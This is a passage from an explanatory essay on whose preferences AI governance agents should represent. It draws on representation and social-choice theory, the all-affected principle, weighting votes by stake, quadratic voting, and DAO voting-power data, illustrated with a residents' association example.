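# Whose values a governance AI agent should represent

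## What a governance AI agent is, and the choices it has to make

A governance AI agent, or governance agent, is an AI system that votes, drafts proposals or makes collective decisions on behalf of a community's members. The community can be an online organisation, the shareholders of a company, the owners of a block of flats or a public body. Most current designs use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read a long proposal, interview a member about it in ordinary language and write out the reasons for a vote. Governance agents appeal largely because communities face more decisions than their members have time to study, and many members never vote.

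The members usually don't all want the same thing, so whoever builds or instructs the agent has to decide whose wishes it serves. Political theorists have argued about this problem for centuries as a question of representation. Economists have worked on it since the middle of the twentieth century as part of social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective choice. With a governance agent, somebody has to write an answer, or at least a default, into software.

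### Three forms

A *personal agent* represents one member. It uses an interview, a written statement or a record of past votes to learn what that member wants, and then votes or argues on the member's behalf. A *community agent* acts for all the members. It takes in everybody's views and produces a single vote, budget or decision. A *mediator* helps people who are present reach agreement. It summarises what they have said and drafts a text that they can accept, amend or reject, as the Habermas Machine does with its group statements.

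Mediators, personal agents and community agents differ in whether they can take account of a member who stays at home. A mediator has no input from her. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that however good the mediator gets, the number of people willing and able to show up still limits participation. A personal agent can speak for her while she is away. Whether a community agent takes her into account depends on how its builders collect views.

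The forms also differ in where members' disagreements get resolved. If ten thousand personal agents vote, the community's ordinary voting rule still has to turn their votes into a result. A community agent combines members' preferences itself, whether or not anyone has written down a rule for doing so. If an operator gives a language model a hundred interviews and asks for the best decision, the model will trade some members' wishes off against others', and the members may have no way of finding out how.

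Real designs combine these forms. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave each person an agent that interviewed them and then argued for them in a group discussion. A separate "Policy Writer" agent acted as mediator, redrafting the policy as the discussion went on. The researchers compared this design with a single AI that interviewed the participant and wrote the policy, and with a discussion that the participant joined directly.

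### Augmented democracy

The idea of giving every citizen a software representative is called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) credits it to César Hidalgo, who introduced it in 2018. The paper defines it as a form of participation between representative and direct democracy, in which software agents let people take part more often, in finer detail or with more knowledge. Anthis and colleagues list earlier proposals for political software agents by other scholars, from 2005 and 2007, when the technology they needed was not yet available.

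The argument for a "digital twin", a personal agent trained on a voter's own preferences, starts from the way parties bundle policies. Bundling spares voters from studying every policy, but a voter who likes a party's tax policy and dislikes its schools policy can't vote for one without the other. Direct democracy would let her vote on each policy separately, but she would have to do all the reading. The twin is supposed to do that reading for her. This depends on the twin getting her preferences right, which is an empirical question. Gudiño-Rosero also allows for a twin that only advises her and leaves the vote to her.

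### Uses under way

The most ambitious plans come from decentralized autonomous organisations, or DAOs: online organisations whose members usually vote with tokens they own. Few of them bother. Droll, Kaushik and Messias, in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, cite earlier findings that only 1% of users vote frequently and that token holders exercise only 15% of the available voting power. Holders can pass their voting power to somebody else, but in several DAOs that has left a few dozen voters with decisive power. (Droll and colleagues' own remedy keeps human representatives and uses AI to help each holder find one with similar values.)

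NEAR, a blockchain network whose token holders vote through a body called the House of Stake, has published the most detailed plans. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, a July 2025 talk at the Ethereum conference EthCC, Rettig (2025) announced work on an "AI President" to govern NEAR, which would be a pure community agent. The written plans were more cautious. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* proposed digital twins for individuals, AI-mediated discussion tools, and "archetypes", ready-made AI personas that would each represent a cluster of like-minded members. Readers found this too much at once. The final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, cut the list to three products: a dashboard that evaluates proposals; a Delegate Agent, planned for the first quarter of 2026, that votes based on those evaluations; and a Manager Agent that adds and removes members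 of working groups.

The dashboard would initially check a proposal for clarity, completeness and adherence to a template, and for its fit with NEAR's mission, vision, values and current strategic priorities. An agent voting on these criteria represents an organisation's mission statement, without considering any member's own preferences. The Foundation left personalisation to a later upgrade.

Token holders may not want a representative at all, although the plans assume they do. House of Stake reported in spring 2026 that only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote had delegated to another address, and its organisers concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. Their plan for April to December 2026 pauses the formal role for endorsed delegates and does not mention AI delegates. But the delegation figures cover only the keenest holders. The case for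 AI representatives rests on people who never locked tokens, and nobody has measured what they want.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a scheme built on personal agents. Rodrigues (2026) reported that each member of a DAO would have an AI model that votes on the thousands of decisions the DAO faces and passes only critical issues back to the member. Cryptographic methods would keep votes private to prevent bribery and coercion, and prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes) would help filter out poor proposals. According to MEXC's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin proposes AI ‘stewards’ to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026), the model would learn from the member's past messages and stated values, and the scheme aimed to stop members from handing their votes to large token holders.

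Shareholder voting involves far more money. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, each of which holds an annual vote on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Many of these investors have long bought advice from two specialist firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Saini, 2026) reported on 7 January 2026 that, according to an internal memo, the bank would stop using such advisers in the United States and rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) added, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the tool would give recommendations to portfolio managers.

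In J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), AI helps to assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research for those 3,000 or so US meetings. The company's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave the decisions to staff, apart from certain cases that go to an outside voting service. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an essay by a political scientist, goes further and presents the change as AI voting for $7 trillion of client assets. That figure is also too high for this purpose, since it includes the wealth-management business. The asset-management arm oversaw about $4.3 trillion at the end of 2025. Proxy IQ therefore advises a representative that is still a company staffed by people, but it is relevant here because a system that recommends votes on thousands of ballots can influence many of them without casting any.

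### A residents' association

As a smaller example, suppose a residents' association of 100 owner households has asked a community agent to choose one of three plans: cutting the monthly fee (F), setting up a small repair fund (G), or insulating the buildings (R). Another 40 households rent their homes there and have no vote.

| Households | Vote | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
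| 45 owner households | Yes | F (cut the fee) | G (repair fund) | R (insulate) |
| 35 owner households | Yes | R (insulate) | G (repair fund) | F (cut the fee) |
| 20 owner households | Yes | G (repair fund) | R (insulate) | F (cut the fee) |
| 40 renting households | No | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

What the agent should do changes with each further choice about whom it counts and how.

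A person has a *preference* for one option over another if, all things considered, they would rather have it. A *ranking* puts all the options in order of preference. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, and the owners hold three of those rankings between them.

Rankings leave out *strength of preference*, which is how much more someone wants one option than another. If u(x) is the benefit a household gets from option x, the household ranks x above y when u(x) is greater than u(y), and the strength of that preference is u(x) − u(y). Two of the 35 households that rank R, G, F are neighbours. One has damp bedrooms and values R at 10, G at 1 and F at 0. The other values R at 10, G at 9 and F at 0. Their ranked ballots are identical, but the first household's preference for R over G is nine times as strong as the second's.

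Adding those numbers across households requires the large assumption that they are all on the same scale. If everything the neighbour reported were multiplied by ten, its own comparisons would come out the same, but its numbers would count ten times as much in the sum. Money is an imperfect common scale because what a household will pay for insulation depends on its income as well as on how cold its home is.

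### One user and many

Getting an AI system to do what one user wants is already hard, and Gudiño-Rosero explains why representing a community is a different problem, not just the same one repeated for each member. A personal twin can be checked against the preferences its user expresses, but no individual's answers can show whether a collective twin is right, because it has to bring conflicting viewpoints together without erasing the diversity behind them. Even perfect interviews with every owner in the association would only produce the table above, which doesn't determine what the association should decide.

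Complaints are also harder to interpret when an agent serves a group. If an agent's only user dislikes what it does, that is at least some evidence of a mistake. In the association, no plan is the first choice of more than 45 owner households, so at least 55 would have preferred something else however well the agent works. Its operator has to decide how much unhappiness is acceptable, and whose, before treating it as a sign of error. Members also have a reason to mislead the agent that a lone user mostly lacks, since a household that exaggerates its damp may get its walls insulated at everyone's expense.

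Some communities can avoid part of this by splitting their votes, though the association cannot. J.P. Morgan Asset Management lets its portfolio teams vote differently on the same question, each according to its own view of its clients' interests, and in 2025 it recorded split votes on 2,198 proposals. It can do this because shares are divisible and the final count happens elsewhere, at the company meeting.

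### Delegates and trustees

DAO members call anyone who receives their voting power a delegate. Political theorists use *delegate* more narrowly, for a representative who does what constituents say they want. A representative who uses their own judgment about what serves constituents is a *trustee*.

Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, who had just sent him to Parliament. Henry Cruger, elected alongside him, had accepted that voters might instruct their member. Burke thought that a representative owes voters his judgment as well as his labour, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". One of his reasons was that Parliament decides after a debate, while instructions leave the decision to people three hundred miles away who haven't heard it. Burke also held that a member of Parliament should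 pursue the good of the whole nation over that of Bristol. This is a separate claim about whose interests count, since a trustee could use independent judgment for Bristol alone.

The argument from debate applies better to some software designs than to others. It has some force when agents interview their members and then exchange arguments, because an agent may then have heard something its member hasn't. It has less force when the agent only reads a proposal and votes. Distance matters little when the agent can send a question to its member's phone.

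J.P. Morgan Asset Management is openly a trustee. It votes on its own reasonable judgment of clients' long-term interests and admits that "we cannot always reconcile our view with the views of individual clients". Buterin's personal agents are closer to delegates, though an agent that decides which issues are critical enough to send back to its owner is exercising some judgment. NEAR's Delegate Agent, as first planned, fits the theorists' sense of "delegate" poorly, because no member would have told it what goals to pursue.

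The delegate's role is harder even to state for a community agent. The owners say they want three different things, so the association's agent can't follow the instruction "Do what the owners say they want" until someone has chosen a way to combine those wishes.

### What "the community's values" leaves open

Suppose the association tells its agent to represent the community's values. That leaves at least four questions for somebody to answer.

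One choice is whose preferences the agent counts at all. Those people have *standing*. The association's rules give votes to owners, but the renting households will also live in the insulated or uninsulated flats. That makes them *stakeholders*, people with a claim to have their interests or views counted whether or not they have a vote. Builders often settle this without much thought. A commenter on NEAR Foundation's draft wrote that coordination should serve "humans - tokenholders - first and foremost", as though the two words meant the same people. Under the final roadmap, another participant asked for elected representatives of each key stakeholder group, and the reply was "What would the key stakeholder groups be?"

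Another choice is *weight*, or how much one stakeholder's preference counts relative to another's. The association could count each household equally, or in proportion to its share of the fees. DAOs usually weight preferences by tokens held. Weighting can also happen well before a vote. In its draft, NEAR Foundation imagined members sharing their chat histories with an AI delegate's memory, and suggested that governing this memory might simply mean weighting the contributions by stake. Large holders would then have more influence over the agent's memory as well as its decisions.

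The agent also needs to know which kind of preference to look for, even if it has only one user. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want in a vote, survey or interview. A *revealed preference* is what their past choices suggest they want. A *reflective preference* is what they would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through. These can differ. For example, an owner might rank the fee cut first on the ballot even though she paid to insulate her own bedroom last winter. She might then change her mind after seeing ten years of heating bills.

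Finally, the agent needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. One rule counts first choices. Others award points for second place, hold a series of head-to-head votes or add up strengths of preference, and each has serious defenders.

Seth Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2017), a paper on proposals to have AI follow the combined ethical views of society, gives a similar list: standing, measurement (how to identify people's views) and aggregation. Baum doesn't list weight separately, but it is useful to do so because a community can agree on who counts and still disagree about how much each person counts. He argued that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover, so designers must make these decisions at the start and can't leave them to the AI. An AI that tries to learn what the community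 wants must first ask someone, and choosing whom to ask is a decision about standing.

An agent could often adopt arrangements that already exist, such as the association's rules, a DAO's token voting or an asset manager's legal duties to its clients. These help a lot with a formal vote, but less with the choices around it, such as which plans the agent drafts, whose complaints appear in its summary, or what it does when the rules require only that it act in the community's interest.

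In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist imitates Proxy IQ by instructing an AI model in the principles of ISS, the voting adviser, and testing it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on over 90% of them, but small changes of wording, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", changed the agreement rate noticeably. This was a small, informal test of one model, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The essay concludes that, whatever the size, someone will have to decide which principles JPMorgan's system follows, and that this choice will help determine the votes.

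## Who counts as a stakeholder, and for how much

Only owners vote in the residents' association. Suppose its agent also asks the 40 renting households, and all of them rank insulation first, the repair fund second and the fee cut last (R, G, F). How much these answers should affect the result depends on whether renters count and, if so, for how much.

### Tests of standing

Under the *membership* test, a decision belongs to the group's members. In a company or a DAO, people usually become members by buying in, so the members are the owners. This makes the test easy to apply, because a register of owners is short and nobody has to work out whom a decision harms. The better argument for the test is that owners put up the money and bear the losses.

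Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) show what can happen when voters don't have to live with the results of their votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In 10 of them, the attackers bought many tokens on the open market, immediately gained voting rights and took the treasury. Some DAOs now require *staking*, which means voters must lock up their tokens for a period and so lose money if their votes do damage. No DAO that uses staking has suffered this kind of attack. A renter who can leave at two months' notice looks a little like a voter with no tokens locked up.

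The weakness of the membership test is that it takes the existing list of members for granted. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) argues that if democratic theory doesn't address who belongs, then a community in which one person in a thousand votes is no less democratic than one in which every adult does. It would also follow that campaigners for women's suffrage were wrong to appeal to democracy.

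That argument works well against states. An association or a DAO can reply that it never claimed to be a democracy for everyone, and that people who dislike it can leave. This reply is weaker the harder it is to leave. Somebody who dislikes a DAO's trading app can often switch in an afternoon, but a renter who wants to leave has to find another flat. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), think that the option of leaving can replace a say in decisions only in large, anonymous groups, and only where the decision doesn't have to fit people's interests in any detail.

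The *subjection* test gives standing to everyone who must obey the rules. A group that imposes rules on people owes them a justification, and giving them a say is a good one. The test also seems to produce a manageable list of stakeholders. Renters would vote on quiet hours and bicycle storage, which bind them, but perhaps not on the maintenance fee, which only owners pay.

However, a rule can do a lot of harm to people it doesn't bind. Goodin's example is a government quota on fish, which binds only that country's fishing fleet but affects everybody who fishes the same stock. The list may also become unmanageable, because many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism, and those foreigners would then have a claim to vote. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the most credible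 account of being subject to a law has serious difficulties, and that the test might work best as one part of a broader test of who is affected.

The *all-affected* test gives standing to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the test's appeal to the intuition that democracy exists to give people the say they want in decisions that significantly affect their lives. A more practical argument goes back at least to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Elements of Politics* that a class without representation risks having its needs neglected, possibly more than under a despot, because the legislature answers to all the other classes. An association run by owners may well look after renters' bedrooms worse than a single landlord would, if the owners' meetings focus on the fee.

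*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adopts this test, defining the stakeholders in an AI system as all affected actors, including the public at large where necessary.

### The argument for counting all affected interests

The fullest defence of the principle is Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

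1. Before a group can decide anything by voting, something has to fix who is in the group.
2. Some ways of fixing this are worse than others by democratic standards. Otherwise white-ruled Rhodesia would count as a democracy, since the people it allowed to vote did vote.
3. The usual ways, such as shared territory or shared history, make sense because people who live close together or have a common past tend to affect one another's interests.
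4. So interests are what matter. Where they come apart from territory or history, the vote should follow the interests.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Goodin spells out in a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*: neighbours tend to have more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other than with strangers. Proximity was a good proxy for such dealings, but it has become a worse one as people have gained the power to affect others far away. Someone could reject the argument by holding that a shared history matters in itself, perhaps because it makes people willing to lose a vote and stay. That seems reasonable for a nation, but it's harder to defend for an association of people who happened to buy flats in the same block.

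Suppose "affects" means "actually affects". If the association insulates, the renters get months of scaffolding and then warm bedrooms, but if it cuts the fee, their flats stay as they are. Whether the decision affects the renters therefore depends on what the association decides, which may depend on whether the renters vote. Goodin considers this version incoherent because nobody could determine who should vote until the vote had been decided.

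Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. The renters count because insulation is one of the options. But whoever controls the list of options can then exclude people. If the owners' committee removed insulation from the list, the renters would lose their vote as well as the plan they most wanted. To prevent this, Goodin counts everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Taken seriously, this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

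Goodin accepts that conclusion as the ideal, though many readers will take it as a refutation, and he grants that the world can't put it into practice. As a fallback, he proposes in the 2007 paper international law that would compensate outsiders for what other people's decisions do to them. He also argues, in *Democratically Binding*, that including too many people does no harm, because people with no interest in a question will vote at random and their votes will make no difference.

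This is true only on average. Say insulation leads the repair fund by 75 votes to 65, and 10,000 indifferent strangers then each toss a coin. The gap between the two halves of the strangers' vote will typically be around 100 votes in one direction or the other, so the ten-vote lead survives only about 54% of the time. (Real strangers might not vote at random anyway. Goodin himself notes the worry about expatriates who still vote in countries they left long ago.)

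Limiting what any one electorate decides seems more promising. In a later essay, Goodin keeps a private sphere that no majority may enter and leaves local matters to local people. Worldwide votes would then cover only matters that cross borders. Another way to limit the principle's effects is to give stakeholders different weights. If a neighbour across the road will notice nothing but the scaffolding, the association can give her a very small weight without worrying about whether she is affected enough to be included. This doesn't help in every case, since a million tiny weights can still add up to a large one.

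Owners also complain that they pay for the insulation, so a renter who votes for it is spending other people's money. But the all-affected principle already counts this, because a bill affects the interests of whoever pays it. The complaint supports giving owners more weight, but it falls far short of justifying giving renters none. Its strength also depends on the leases, because a landlord who can pass the cost on in the rent isn't really bearing it.

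Saunders's *Defining the demos* (2012) argues instead that democratic procedures are about people acting together, so we should ask what a group may do rather than who gets to decide. On this view, any collection of people may run its common affairs for mutual benefit, as long as it doesn't make outsiders worse off. The owners could then choose without the renters, but could not, for instance, save money by letting the roof leak into rented rooms.

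This is attractive for a governance agent because writing "never do X to renters" into its instructions is easier than giving renters a vote. But it needs a baseline for what counts as harm. Renters and owners, for example, will probably disagree about whether refusing to insulate a cold flat harms the renters or only withholds a benefit.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

The association cannot avoid this theory by holding a vote on whether renters should vote, because the result can depend on who votes. Suppose 40 of the 100 owners are in favour, and so are all 40 renting households. The proposal fails by 60 to 40 if only owners vote on it and passes by 80 to 60 if renters vote too, so each electorate would endorse itself. A vote on which of the two should decide would raise the same problem.

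The political theorist Frederick Whelan, whom Arrhenius quotes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, pointed out that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions and that it presupposes the group already exists. Theorists call this the boundary problem. The same problem arises in deciding how much weight each stakeholder group should get. Bachmann and colleagues say these weights should be set democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, but somebody would still have to choose the council's members.

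In practice, groups start with their existing electorate and let it admit newcomers, an approach with a discouraging history. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper predicted that the middle classes, once they had the vote, would help working people get it too, but Goodin recounts that they mostly lost interest. Goodin adds that existing voters' preferences about who else should vote should carry no moral weight. For example, the landed gentry's preference that farm labourers have no vote was no reason to deny them one.

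None of this makes the choice arbitrary. Housing law could bind the association, and the association can debate the tests above and find some arguments better than others. But it can't treat a vote of the owners as neutral evidence that owners are the right people to ask.

### People who cannot speak

If insulation lasts thirty years and households stay for ten on average, about two thirds of the households that will live with the decision haven't arrived yet. They count under the all-affected principle. Goodin calls people who don't exist yet "ontologically disenfranchised" because nobody can collect their ballots.

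For people in the far future, Goodin would rather set down public duties in law than rely on guardians like those courts appoint for children. A guardian needs to know a person's interests and care enough to act on them. Parents usually do both for their children, but Goodin thinks that knowledge and concern fade quickly with distance in time. He might also have a Commissioner for the Future who can complain when the state breaches its duties. Present majorities would have no right to ignore those duties, even though they could vote to do so.

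Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from the more general principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to what they have at stake. People should represent themselves where they can, and otherwise a trustee should take over their share of power. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests, so one person may have different trustees for different subjects. They suggest relying on the electorate as a whole to represent children's long-term political interests and the interests of future generations.

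Voters in the association have at least some reason to consider future residents. An owner who plans to sell has an incentive to think about the next owner, because buyers may pay more for a warm flat. Future renters have weaker protection, because today's renters won't be selling them anything.

The association could ask an AI agent to speak for future residents. The agent would have to be a trustee in the political theorists' sense, because future residents can't be interviewed and can't complain if it gets them wrong. It is hard to decide how many votes the agent should have. With one vote per owner household, the repair fund beats insulation by 65 to 35, so a trustee who favours insulation needs more than 30 votes to change the outcome. If each future household counted as much as a present one, the trustee would hold about two thirds of all the votes and could decide everything alone.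 Giving the agent a fixed duty, such as keeping the building in sound condition, looks safer than giving it a bloc of votes that nobody can check.

### Equal votes, and votes by stake

These results come from head-to-head votes between each pair of plans, under four ways of weighting the households. Later sections compare other voting rules. Among the owners, group F holds 60% of the floor area, group R holds 30% and group G holds 10%.

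| Who counts, and for how much | G against F | R against G | R against F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, by floor area (%) | 40 to 60 | 30 to 70 | 40 to 60 | F (cut the fee) |
| Owners, one vote per household | 55 to 45 | 35 to 65 | 55 to 45 | G (repair fund) |
| Owners, plus renters at half a vote | 75 to 45 | 55 to 65 | 75 to 45 | G (repair fund) |
| Owners, plus renters at a full vote | 95 to 45 | 75 to 65 | 95 to 45 | R (insulate) |

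Each of the three plans wins somewhere in this table, even though nobody changes their mind. If w is the weight of a renting household, insulation gets 35 + 40w votes against the repair fund's 65, so it leads only when w is greater than 0.75. Admitting the renters therefore doesn't change the decision by itself. Owners who agree that renters should count for something might still disagree about whether a renting household's weight should be between three quarters of a vote and a whole vote, the range that matters here.

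The usual argument for equal votes is that people are of equal worth. Goodin offers a practical one. Voters for a parliament choose representatives who will decide many different things. One voter has more at stake in farming and another in schools, but these differences should roughly balance out over the whole range of decisions, so nobody has to measure them. He accepts that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board or a water board. Residents' associations and most DAOs are much closer to a water board than to a parliament.

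Brighouse, a philosopher, and Fleurbaey, an economist, argue that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes rather than equal. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, understood as her flourishing and not just her money. Strong feelings about a decision are not enough to give her a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this principle explains much of what people already accept, including local control of local matters and each person's authority over her own body. It supports equal votes when stakes are roughly equal.

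Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one of them and slightly annoys the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one. If each proposal matters more to its supporter than to its two opponents combined, weighting votes by stake passes all three, and each person gets the proposal they care about most.

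Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about weighted voting. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that turns this into a score. If f is concave (it flattens out as it rises), the same improvement raises the score more for someone who is worse off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, and everyone is assumed to vote for whichever option is better for them. The total weight of the votes for x is then the total score those voters would gain if x were chosen over y, and the total weight of the votes for y is the total score those voters would lose. So x wins if and only if the sum of everybody's scores is higher under x than under y.

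Because the results follow a single number for each option, majorities can't form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The weights must be calculated separately for each pair, because a household may care a lot about R against F but very little about R against G.

Voting by stake could lead the association to choose insulation even if no renters are counted. Among the owner households, 35 prefer R to G and 65 prefer G to R. R wins if the 35 have, on average, more than 1.86 times as much at stake as the 65 (65 divided by 35). That is easy to imagine when one side has damp bedrooms and the other has a mild preference.

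Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake gives the size of a person's interest but not its direction, so an agent with detailed information about people's stakes would still need a vote. For example, the insulation plan may greatly affect ground-floor households, but the agent would still have to ask whether they want it.

Angell and Huseby accept weighting by stake but reject this version of it. They object, among other things, that two equally well-off people would get equal weights even if the decision hugely affected one and barely affected the other. They seem to misread the theorem, in which a person's weight is the difference the decision makes to them, so the hugely affected person would get a much larger weight.

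Their better objection is that somebody has to choose f, and so decide how much extra priority the badly off should get. People disagree about that and would expect to vote on it. A governance agent that weighted votes this way would have a theory of justice built into it before anybody had voted.

There is also a practical problem, which applies to their own proposal too. Asking people how much they have at stake invites them to exaggerate, as Goodin warns. An agent could instead use evidence such as damp readings, heating bills or the length of a lease, which is imperfect but hard to inflate.

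### Votes by competence

John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this. They argue that expertise helps a person see whether a plan will achieve its aim, but doesn't make her understand other people's interests better or care more about advancing them. They think experts should have influence by persuading other voters with reasons. They do allow a minimum threshold of competence where there is a publicly defensible measure of it, such as age for children, but they treat everyone above the threshold as equal.

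They make an exception where people all have the same interests and differ only in what they know. For example, if all the households in the association want the roof to last and disagree only about whether it will survive another five winters, it makes sense to give a structural engineer more weight on that question, but not on who should pay.

### Votes by ownership

When votes are allocated by ownership, a group's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. The owners who want to lower the fee hold 60% of the floor area, and so 60% of the votes. If they vote together, they decide every vote, and the owners of the other 40% can't change the result.

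Brighouse and Fleurbaey list shareholder voting as an everyday case of power in proportion to stakes, which may be true for purely financial decisions. But wealth is a bad measure of stakes in general. Angell and Huseby say that if a project would cost a small group of poor people a site central to their way of life, they may have stronger interests than a billionaire with a lot of money in the project.

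Pahari and colleagues measured how far ownership concentrates voting power in DAOs. They chose 48 public, active DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain with large treasuries, read the software that governs each one, and recorded who held its tokens on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

Several mechanisms that DAOs introduced for good reasons make this worse. Three quarters of the DAOs (36) require holders to register before they can vote, and on average only 21% of the eligible tokens are registered. Many of the unregistered tokens are held by exchanges and lending services, which often can't or don't vote on their depositors' behalf.

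Staking keeps attackers out, but holders don't like locking up their tokens for as long as four years, so they pass them to intermediaries that lock the tokens and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, a large trading platform, and another, Aura, controls 65% in Balancer. The staking rule was supposed to give power to people who bear the consequences of their decisions, but in these DAOs much of that power has gone to firms acting for people who wanted the returns without the votes.

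Delegation also tends to concentrate power, though less consistently. In a fifth of the DAOs, counting delegated votes raises the top ten wallets' share of voting power by at least five percentage points, and in Gitcoin by 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it makes almost no difference.

These figures count wallets rather than people. One rich holder may use several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher, and an exchange's wallet may hold tokens for thousands of customers, which would make it lower. The sample also consists of rich DAOs, but even with these limitations, 39 out of 48 is a large share.

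Some plans would give every token holder a personal agent. These agents could vote with many of the tokens that nobody votes with now, which might dilute the power of the people who already vote, but the ten largest holders would still have as many tokens as before.

### Votes by strength of feeling

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed giving everyone the same total voting power, to spread over decisions as they like. People could then use more of it on what matters most to them, and the rich wouldn't get extra votes for having more property at stake. *Quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl did much to develop, also gives each voter a budget of credits, but each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the one before. Casting v votes uses v² credits in total, so the vth vote alone uses 2v − 1. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4, three use 9 and ten use 100.

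Each extra vote costs more than the last so that people reveal how much they care. If every vote cost one credit, a voter would do best to spend her whole budget on the question she cared about most, even if she cared only slightly less about another. Under quadratic pricing, she should buy votes on each question until another vote isn't worth the credits. If a vote is equally likely to change the result on every question, she will cast votes in proportion to the strength of her preferences.

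The two neighbours submitted identical ranked ballots, but the household with damp bedrooms prefers R to G by 9 points and its neighbour by only 1. Quadratic voting can record this difference. If a new bicycle shed is worth 3 points to each household, and each has 100 credits for the two questions, the damp household should cast about 9.5 votes for insulation and 3.2 for the shed. Its neighbour should cast about 3.2 for insulation and 9.5 for the shed.

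But the damp household gets only three times as many votes for a preference nine times as strong. A fixed budget measures how much a question matters to someone compared with their other concerns, so a household with a lot at stake in everything gets no more credits than one that hardly cares about anything. Angell and Huseby make a similar complaint about Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme. They say it distributes voting power equally for its own sake, without regard for how the votes affect people's lives.

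Fake identities are a more immediate problem. Someone with 10,000 credits in one account can cast 100 votes on a question. If she splits the credits among 100 accounts, each can cast 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Quadratic voting therefore works only where somebody checks voters' identities. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only two do this. One of them, Goldfinch, has just 0.43% of its tokens registered to vote. An association of 140 households could check identities much more easily.

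In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested quadratic voting in an experiment with 183 people who had visual impairments or lived in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. AI companies rarely consult either group. Participants considered how an image generator should handle stereotypes when a user asks for, say, a picture of a nurse helping a CEO. They discussed the question with an AI system, had access to a discussion forum, and then voted on four options, including leaving the model unchanged and having it learn each user's preferences.

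The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Half used quadratic voting and half ranked the options. Within each half, either everyone had the same number of tokens or 20% of the people had 80% of the tokens.

The voting method changed how people spread their tokens across the options (p = 0.02, in an analysis that appears to cover 102 of the participants). The clearest effect was that the option of using additional information about the user received a share of tokens about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. In the same analysis, how tokens were distributed among participants had no detectable effect on how people spread them across the options.

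The paper reports that different set-ups produced different winners, but the same option, learning users' preferences, has the highest per-person average in all four conditions. Those averages count everyone equally, so they could hide a win that came from a few large holders.

Participants who used quadratic voting rated their method fairer than those who used ranking did, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.04). People in the equal-token conditions were less inclined to think that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost a full point. Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored highest on giving people a meaningful voice.

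But quadratic voting did worse on some other ratings, such as civil liberties and participation. With more than twenty ratings, at least one would probably reach p = 0.05 by chance, so the fairness result on its own is weak evidence. The evidence for the dislike of the 20/80 split is much stronger. That dislike also counts against token voting, because many DAOs distribute power in a similar way.

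### Letting stakeholders set the weights

Someone has to choose which of these schemes to use. In the *WeBuildAI* experiment, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the stakeholders choose. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that can use it and finds volunteers to deliver it. Each participant built a small computer model of their views on who should get a donation, partly by choosing between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in things like distance, poverty and how recently they had received food. When a donation came in, the models' rankings of the possible recipients served as votes.

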